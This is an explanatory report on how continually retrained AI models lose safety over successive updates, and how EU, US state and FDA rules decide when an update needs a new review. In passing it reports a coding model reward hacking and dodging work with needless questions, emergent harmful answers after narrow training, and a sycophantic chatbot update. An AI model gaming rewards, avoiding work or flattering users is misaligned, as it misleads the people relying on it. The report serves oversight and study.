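SafeAnchor, the paper's own method, finds the directions in which changing the weights would most affect safe behaviour and removes most of each update's change in those directions. It also repeats some safety training if refusals fall too far below their original rate. With this method, the model never lost more than 2.7 points in a round. A test that allowed a three-point loss from the previous version would have passed the model in all five rounds, although the total loss was 9.8 points. The same test against the original model would have failed it in the second round.

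These were small, old models, and each round changed the subject matter more than a typical weekly update would. Nobody has published a similar series for thousands of small updates to a current frontier model. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) finds that, within a single training run on harmless data, the weights drift cumulatively in unsafe directions.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation. Safe behaviour depends heavily on a few directions among billions, so a harmless task should rarely push the weights along them. At first it doesn't. But the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move, and this can bend their path towards the sensitive directions. Under Springer and colleagues' assumptions, the distance moved in those directions after training time *t* grows at least as fast as γ*t*², where γ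 measures the bending. The harm grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by the sharpness λ of the sensitive directions, so it grows at least in proportion to

λγ²*t*⁴.

Doubling the training time would then multiply this lower bound by 16, so a good early test result would be a poor guide to later ones. The theorem covers only the early part of training and assumes that the original model was perfectly aligned. Guo and colleagues' unprotected model had lost 13, 30 and 48 points after one, two and three rounds, which is much closer to a steady decline.

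Further training does not always do this damage. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training improved safety in one family of models, UltraMedical, and reduced it in three others. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that methods designed to prevent forgetting preserved safety well, particularly one that replays stored examples. Guo and colleagues object that this study tested only one round of training at a time.

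The choice of safety test also matters, because a developer who tracks only a general benchmark can miss most of a model's decline in safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied models that train on data they generate themselves. One coding model's rate of safe answers on a general benchmark fell from 70.5% to 63.5%, while its refusal rate for risky coding requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

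### Narrow training with broad effects

A narrow set of bad examples can affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none. One answer recommended a hitman to someone tired of their husband. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when users had explicitly requested it.

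This matters for retraining loops because their data can contain bad behaviour that nobody intended to reward. Betley and colleagues cite other work that produced the same effect by training models on reward hacking. Composer learned to reward hack with its invalid tool calls, but Cursor's account does not mention any wider change in its behaviour.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They note that GPT-4o's 20% rate came from eight questions selected for interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In the models they could examine during training, the harmful behaviour mostly appeared after the model had learned the coding task. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping training early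 avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early would work, because in their experiments the model kept improving at the task after the harmful behaviour began. Their evidence comes from a 32-billion-weight model, a size at which Schreiber and Goldstein rarely saw the effect. But Schreiber and Goldstein count a checkpoint as safe if they found no significant harm in it, the weaker of the two rules Zhang and colleagues compared. A loop that retrains on similar data every few hours also has no obvious stopping point. And *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate depends substantially on which model judges the answers and what threshold it uses, so a developer who changes the judge between versions may create or hide a trend.

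### Training on model-written text

Deployment data from a chatbot or coding tool include text that the model wrote. If developers train each generation only on the previous generation's output, quality declines, a problem known as model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known demonstration, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, in which rare events disappeared from the data and the model's behaviour narrowed. For example, if a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained on that sample may never produce it.

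That result depends on discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in one of several replies listed in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026), kept the original data and added each generation's output to them. A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose a model learns only an average, from *n* records, and then generates *n* new records around its estimate for the next round. The first estimate has variance σ²/*n*. If each round replaces the old data, every round adds another σ²/*n*, and after 52 rounds the variance is 52 times as large. If the developer keeps everything, the records from round *t* make up only 1/*t* of the total, so their sampling error adds σ²/(*n t*²). The variance is then

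(σ²/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds 1.65 times its starting value. This is the same series that keeps Sun and colleagues' error budget finite.

Researchers now largely agree on the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that models trained only on generated data inevitably collapse and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. They disagree about mixtures of real and generated data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively, while *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

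Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as performing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, keeping the original data doesn't prevent collapse in the simple case. Fifty-two rounds of real records would have cut the variance to 1/52 of its starting value. With the accumulated mixture, the variance ends slightly above where it began, so the model has degraded little but has gained nothing from a year of its own output.

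The loops at Cursor and OpenAI differ from these experiments because users add information when they edit, reject or rate what the model wrote. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites evidence that checking generated data well enough can reduce collapse. Running generated code is a good check, while users' approval is a weaker one because it rewards flattery. Keeping the original data is more useful for a chatbot than for a video recommender, because the recommender's data soon go out of date.

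## When does the law treat an updated model as a new one?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require a new review only when a change to a model's weights crosses a threshold, such as a "substantial modification" or a "material" change. They leave smaller updates to the developer's own monitoring. The EU's AI Act (2024) has one threshold for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and different rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The developer of a chatbot that changes every week could have to carry out two full risk assessments a year or 52, depending on what counts as "material".

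### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Social media recommenders, coding assistants and general chatbots are not normally high-risk. But a company that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system, which makes it legally responsible for that system.

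Before release, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses in Annex III, providers assess their own systems, so they may not have to wait for a regulator when a new assessment is needed.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. Its *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the changed system should count as a new one. A customer who makes the modification becomes the provider.

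*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system to judge staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated it |
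| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies, not only entry-level jobs | Unclear |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts results between demographic groups | Unclear |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

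The third change is ordinary periodic retraining. A literal reading of the definition would cover most retraining, because new weights nearly always affect accuracy, which is one of the high-risk requirements. CERRE argues for a narrower reading that excludes routine updates, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which CERRE's paper appeared, and they would benefit from the narrower reading. But the literal reading would also discourage providers from correcting a biased model quickly.

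### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach when it approves change control plans for medical devices.

Online learning clearly qualifies, since the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Monthly retraining by a company's engineers fits that description less well. The difference may not matter much, because Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns by itself.

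It is less clear how precise the plan has to be. A provider might say only that it will retrain the model weekly on new applications, which permits almost any result, or it might promise that accuracy for every demographic group will stay within two points of the assessed figure. CERRE says that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but recognises that providers can choose strategically how broad to make that assessment. Medical devices must also satisfy a separate EU regulation, and Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the rules apply to products that keep learning.

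Feedback loops make a precise plan harder to write. A provider that promises a certain accuracy has to predict how people will react to models it has not yet trained. A poorly chosen limit could also penalise success. For example, the hospital model described earlier would fail a plan that required at least 30% precision, because successful treatment had lowered its precision.

The Act improves on some approval rules by comparing a change with the initial assessment, not with the last version. This fixed reference helps prevent gradual decline. However, the definition applies to "a change", so a provider could argue that each small loss, taken alone, does not affect compliance. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has amounted to a substantial modification. That would close the gap, with little extra work for a provider that already keeps the originally assessed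 version for comparison.

A planned update to one model can also cause problems in other models that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one model scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first model's vendor follows its approved plan and recalibrates the model on newer patients, which improves its accuracy. But a "high-risk" score now means something different, so the other two models may be working outside the range for which their vendors tested them. None of the three has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

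### Feedback loops and monitoring

If a high-risk system continues to learn after deployment, Article 15(4) requires its provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. This would apply to a hiring model that learns from the careers of people it helped select, but not to a frozen model, even though a frozen model's scores can distort the outcomes on which a developer trains its successor. Article 10, on training data, covers part of that problem by requiring providers to look for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

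Two other articles apply whether or not the model keeps learning. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life, with regular reviews. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still complies. Neither specifies how often this must be done. The Commission was going to require a standard template for monitoring plans, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

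The amendments also let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Without data on ethnicity, a lender can hardly tell whether its retraining loop is shutting out an ethnic group. The new provision permits this processing outside the high-risk category but does not require it.

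### When the high-risk duties begin

None of these duties has practical effect yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The rules on new assessments and monitoring are in other parts of the Act, but they depend on the definition of a high-risk system, which takes effect on the same dates.

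Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. This adds another threshold, which is difficult to apply to retrained models. Suppose a company releases a hiring model in November 2027 and retrains it every week without changing its structure or purpose. If new weights do not count as a change of design, the model could change for years without an initial assessment, leaving no baseline for judging updates. If they do count, the exemption would end with the first retraining. The exemption has a final date, 2 August 2030, only for systems intended for use by public authorities.

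### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation up to date, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most advanced models have also had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk of a model helping people to make biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model is in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

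Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an update by a model's own provider does not create a new model. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities from a huge quantity of data, and includes everything the same provider does to the model after that, before or after release. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

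A provider's duties last as long as the model does, even if the developer retrains it thousands of times without ever having a "new" one. The Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously, combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

Treating all the versions as one model also means adding up the computation used to train them. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to pre-train a model and another 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> on each weekly update. The model would reach the threshold for systemic risk after 40 weeks, although no single update was large. The Commission tells providers to track computing use throughout the lifecycle and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

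The rule is different when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for the computing power used in the modification is a third of that used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. The company's duties then cover only the modification, except that it takes on the full systemic-risk duties for a modified systemic-risk model.

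The threshold is useful because a company can calculate it before it starts training, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give harmful answers to unrelated questions by training it on 6,000 examples, which would have taken a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

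### The Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out in more detail what a provider should do about systemic risk between releases. The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show another way that they comply with the Act. xAI, whose chatbot Grok has reportedly followed a weekly update cycle, signed the chapter on safety and security.

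Under Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. They choose these points and must justify them. A trigger might be a date, an amount of further training, or a wider group of users. If the results are worrying, signatories broaden their assessment or carry out a full one.

In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and assesses the model again. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies. The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

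Signatories must complete this process before first releasing a model and, under Measure 7.6, again when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for calling the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, including a change from further training. If signatories made the change deliberately, they must finish the assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. For other changes, they have a "reasonable amount of time" to do this after learning of the change.

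That distinction matters for online learning. An engineer who releases a new checkpoint has changed the model deliberately. If a model gradually becomes more willing to help hackers because of what its users rewarded, its developer may have chosen the learning method but not the result. The developer could argue that it only has to assess the change after discovering it, by which time users already have the changed model. A regulator could reply that turning on online learning was itself the deliberate change, and that the developer should have assessed its likely effects beforehand.

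There is also a deadline. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting (such as access to tools) have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified.

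The first exception covers only models that have not changed at all, even immaterially, so a developer that retrains weekly could rarely use it. The third is more useful. It requires that the model score no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and that there be no other reason to expect materially more risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result. A developer therefore can't compare each week's version with the previous week's unless the earlier version qualifies as a reference. This prevents a chain of comparisons in which small losses could accumulate.

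### A weekly chatbot update

If a signatory retrains its most capable chatbot every week on users' conversations, the Commission's guidelines count all the versions as one model. If no update makes a material difference and no exception applies, the signatory runs light tests at its trigger points and completes two full assessments a year, each covering about 26 updates. If every update makes a material difference, it must complete 52 full assessments a year, each before the update is released.

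The Code does not define "material" numerically, so the developer is the first to judge whether an update qualifies. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released before the Code existed, shows how difficult that judgement can be. The update clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the Code is concerned with large-scale risks, and its definition of harmful manipulation refers to "strategic distortion" of people's beliefs or behaviour. Flattering everyone may not meet that definition, although Samwald and colleagues list public mental health among the risks that signatories should consider. OpenAI's tests also gave it little reason to think anything important had changed. A developer in the same position today could call the update immaterial in good faith.

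A developer that tests less is less likely to find grounds for a full assessment. The Code limits this problem by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations and monitoring after release. Signatories must also give independent evaluators access to their most capable versions, and normally may not train on those evaluators' tests. But a developer may replace a version twice before the evaluators finish testing it.

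The weekly update may also affect companies that use the chatbot in high-risk products. A recruitment tool built on it could start ranking applicants differently even though the firm that made the tool changed nothing. The European Union's 2026 amendments make it explicit that suppliers of AI models must agree in writing with providers of high-risk systems on the information and technical access they will supply, and add fines for breaches. The recruitment firm could use that agreement to secure advance notice of updates, or the right to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

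### A five-hour coding update

For a coding model like Cursor's Composer, the first question is who counts as its provider. Cursor built Composer 2 on another company's model, Kimi K2.5. Whether Cursor became the provider of a general-purpose model depends mainly on how much training it added. If it added less than the threshold amount, the duties for general-purpose models would remain with the original provider, which has no part in the five-hour loop.

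A company could cross the threshold gradually. If each five-hour update used 0.05% of the computing power that trained the original model, the total would pass one third after 667 updates, or about 139 days. The threshold makes sense only if these updates count together, since a company could otherwise avoid it by splitting up its training.

Suppose the company does become the provider, the model has systemic risk, and the company has signed the Code. Updating the model every five hours for six months would produce about 876 checkpoints. Hardly any would differ materially from the one before, but the last might differ a great deal from the first. The Code's test refers to the justification in the latest Model Report, so the company should compare each checkpoint with the version it assessed for that report.

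When a new checkpoint would make the total change material, the developer must hold it back until a full assessment is complete. A four-week wait would mean missing about 134 cycles. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to find that the change is not yet material, or to begin the assessment before the model reaches the limit. It can start early only if it has set a measurable limit in advance.

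Testing on users before a full release complicates both examples. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It allows such tests for high-risk systems with a plan, registration and participants' consent. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. It also points out that an A/B test of an updated high-risk system could count either as research or as release of the modified system. In a loop like Cursor's, which trains on users' reactions, such a test is both research and release.

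### Are these laws already continuous?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative objects that the AI Act assumes development and deployment are separate stages. Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires risk management and monitoring throughout a system's life, and that the Commission treats a general-purpose model as the same model before and after release. The Code also requires signatories to stop using or supplying a model if its systemic risks become unacceptable, whether or not they have just updated it.

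The reply is largely right about what developers must monitor, but weaker on what they must do before a change reaches users. A high-risk provider needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and a signatory has to delay an update for a full assessment only if the change is material. Between those events, developers mostly decide how often to check the model and what to check. If a model changes 52 times in a year, the AI Office may receive only two reports on it during that year.

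This arrangement is reasonable if the developer's tests would reveal a dangerous change. A regulator could not read 1,752 reports a year, and most would describe trivial differences. But the duty to monitor doesn't solve the measurement problems that arise when a model influences its own data. A provider could comply with Article 72 by tracking accuracy every day and still mistake a helpful hospital model for a failing one.

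### Yearly reviews under the Digital Services Act

By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from recommender systems. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The assessment covers the whole service and its effects on matters such as elections and public health, so there is still a service to assess after one checkpoint replaces another.

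A recommender that received new weights every minute, as ByteDance's Monolith did in 2022, would change more than 500,000 times between annual assessments. Platforms must make an extra assessment before deploying a feature likely to have a critical impact on their risks, but retraining an existing recommender on new clicks would not normally count as a new feature. A gradual change in what the recommender promotes could therefore go up to a year without a formal assessment.

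The two EU laws overlap when a platform contains a chatbot. Under the 2026 amendments, the platform's yearly assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system embedded in it, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Grok, for example, is built into the social network X. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against X, partly over whether the company had assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them. Adding a chatbot to a platform is a much clearer trigger for a risk assessment than the weekly retraining that follows.

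### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when the developer started from someone else's model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law does not require approval before release.

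SB 53 has no numerical test for "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It must review the framework at least once a year, and the state can fine it for not following its own rules. Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare companies' definitions and criticise weak ones, but a company can still choose a definition that few updates will meet.

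New York's RAISE Act also requires a report for a substantially modified model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under either law, a company that retrains its model every five hours could base its criterion on the total change since its last report, which would count the combined effect of hundreds of updates. It could instead judge each update separately, and might then never have to publish another report on that model.

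## Can updates be approved before they are made?

A regulator can approve an update in advance if the developer can specify what will change, how it will test the updated model and what result is good enough. The FDA does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The method suits a model with one narrow task and a reliable test. Few manufacturers have used it so far.

### From a 2019 proposal to the current guidance

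Most medical devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another application. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that AI devices took a median of 151 days to get through this route in 2024. If a manufacturer retrained its model every quarter and applied each time, it would usually have a new version ready before the FDA had cleared the previous one.

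The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the FDA's approach back to a 2019 discussion paper, which proposed reviewing planned changes along with the device. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the law on medical devices. A manufacturer now needs no further application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version and keeps its three-part structure. A 2024 draft would extend such plans to all devices, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finishing it among the FDA's priorities for 2026.

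### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the planned changes. In the 2024 version, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples include retraining on new data of the same type to improve accuracy, adding inputs such as data from another make of scanner or the patient's age, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The manufacturer also states whether people or software will make each change, whether all customers will get the same one, and how often updates will happen. The 2025 version keeps these questions, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

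The second part is the protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original and the latest one. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep.

A version that fails the test stays out of service. The only exception is that the manufacturer may rerun the test if it investigates and finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if someone loaded the wrong files, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to look for such a cause when they dislike a result.

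The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Retraining a model to miss fewer cases might add a few false alarms, and so might adapting it to work with a cheaper scanner. Each increase could be acceptable by itself, but together they could overload the staff who respond to the alarms.

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, it does not intend to re-review changes that comply with the plan. The manufacturer documents those changes in its own quality system. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal. Section 515C also requires a competitor claiming equivalence to compare its device with the version from before any changes under the plan, which limits how far unreviewed updates can spread.

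### Limits on what a plan can cover

No plan can change a device's intended use, and the FDA rules out most changes to the diseases and patients the device is for. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, and trains it to detect collapsed lungs too. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer still has to apply again because the plan did not include detecting collapsed lungs.

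Automatic updates can qualify for advance approval. The FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes the changes, including for devices that adapt continuously during use, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much such updates can change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". Because a version that fails its test must stay out of service, a device that learns online would have to hold back each update until that update passed.

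The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and Health Canada support the same approach. In 2023, they and the FDA published joint principles that call for clearly defined and verifiable changes, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices lets manufacturers include a plan in a licence application. The principles are not law, and a plan authorised by the FDA does not permit updates in the UK or Canada. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a separate exemption for planned changes.

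### A model retrained every quarter

Suppose a company sells a model that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The original version detects 90% of cases, and the company wants to retrain it every quarter on new X-rays from its customers. The figures in this example are illustrative, because the FDA does not prescribe numerical limits.

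| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Allowed change | New weights each quarter, trained on adult X-rays from scanner types already covered, with the same structure, inputs and output |
| Test set | X-rays from five hospitals that supply no training data, including 412 collapsed lungs that specialists have confirmed |
| Acceptance limits | Statistical evidence that sensitivity and specificity are each less than three points below those of the original and of the latest version, with separate checks by age, sex and scanner |
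| Rollback | Return to the previous version within a day if the model finds fewer than 170 of the latest 200 confirmed cases |
| Notice to users | A week before release, hospitals receive the version number, the old and new scores and any known weaknesses, and may postpone the update |

The number of test cases depends on how often two versions disagree and how small a loss the test must rule out. For an 80% chance of passing an update that is exactly as good as the version it is compared with, the company needs about

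*n* = 6.2*d*/*m*²,

where *d* is the share of cases that only one of the two versions gets right and *m* is the margin. With *d* = 0.06 and *m* = 0.03, *n* is about 412. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the company has to search through about 20,600 X-rays to find that many.

The rollback rule would trigger by chance in about 1% of batches if sensitivity were still 90%, and would trigger in about 95% if sensitivity had fallen to 80%. This monitoring is more reliable than for a model that predicts deterioration, because successful treatment can make a correct prediction look false but cannot remove a collapsed lung from an existing X-ray. But radiologists who rely on the model may overlook the cases it misses, so some radiologists should read a sample of X-rays without seeing its output. The FDA lists rollback among the questions a manufacturer should consider, but not as a fixed requirement.

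Notice of updates matters because doctors learn from experience when to trust a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) consider cases where a user cannot understand why an updated model gives a different output for the same input. They propose telling users only about changes above a set threshold, to avoid overloading them. Four notices a year are manageable, but a model updated every five hours would require four or five a day if every update were announced.

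### How many devices have a plan?

Published counts of AI devices with predetermined change control plans disagree. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and 15 of those 28 were radiology devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026. Of these, 22 dated from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024, fewer than the 15 that Almarie and colleagues found.

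These figures cannot all be right. They may conflict partly because the FDA's records do. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the public database disagreed with the device's summary. Either way, most AI devices have no plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity, but a manufacturer that rarely updates its device has little need for a plan.

In radiology, at least, the plans mostly cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. Among the 43 devices in Dabek's study, 90% disclosed a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Of the notification plans, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, and only 30% on contacting users directly. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.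 Manufacturers may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but hospitals cannot check them.

None of these studies identifies an authorised device that learns continuously, but one could exist without its public summary making this clear.

### One published update

The most detailed public result concerns Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan for updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the device uses the first version instead. The research team includes staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

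Both versions were run on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version found three more cases and raised three fewer false alarms, increasing sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant. The plan required evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse on each measure, and the new version passed easily. That margin alone would allow it to find nearly a quarter fewer cases than the original. But it also had to meet the original's pass marks, a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%, which left less room for decline.

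This shows that a manufacturer can complete an update under a plan without making the device noticeably worse. It is weak evidence about periodic retraining, because IMVARIA made one deliberate change and did not retrain the original part of the model. A plan also preserves only what its tests measure. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study that found researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness. If nobody knows whether the original device helps patients, showing that an update is about as accurate does not establish whether the update helps them.

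### Changes that nobody planned

A plan covers only the changes the manufacturer anticipated. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this without a new application. This is reasonable because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm, and the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

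Requiring a new application is harder to defend in other cases. A manufacturer of ventilator software that makes exactly the change in its plan must still apply again if it has to use a different method to establish the right answers for the test. A plan can also delay repairs. When Cursor's Composer learned to avoid work by asking unnecessary questions, staff corrected this by changing the reward function. Under a strict plan that did not allow changes to the reward function, they would have needed approval first.

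Rollback is the best response to the last problem, because a plan can authorise it in advance and it gives users a safe version while the regulator reviews the repair. A broader plan would mean fewer new applications, but the FDA expects more comprehensive testing to support it. Changing a plan generally requires a new application, so a manufacturer cannot simply widen it when an update falls outside it.

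### Test sets that wear out

Reusing a test set each quarter makes its results less trustworthy. Suppose engineers make 20 versions of the X-ray model that are all as good as the original, test them on the same 412 cases and keep the one that scores highest. If the versions' chance errors are independent, that version will look about 2.3 points better than the original. The engineers can then build the next quarter's model on whatever made it score well, which may be a peculiarity of those 412 patients.

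Test sets also go out of date. Both versions of Fibresolve were tested on the same patient data, which registries and trials collected between 2005 and 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the data is not independent validation, but they argue that it is much more efficient than running a new clinical study for each update.

The FDA asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about a reused test set, and how newer data will supplement or replace old data. One answer is to have an outside body hold the X-rays and tell the company only whether a version passed. Another is to replace 25% of the cases each quarter, so that no case is used for more than a year. The company would then need 103 new X-rays showing a collapsed lung each quarter instead of 412, and would have to collect about 5,150 X-rays to find them. Each new version would still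 be tested on the same cases as the version it is compared with. Doing both is practical for a company that updates quarterly, but a company that updates every few hours would have to reuse its cases far more often.

### When each hospital has its own version

A single model may work badly at a hospital with unusual patients or equipment, so the FDA allows plans in which each site gets its own version. The manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a change. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only where it is relevant.

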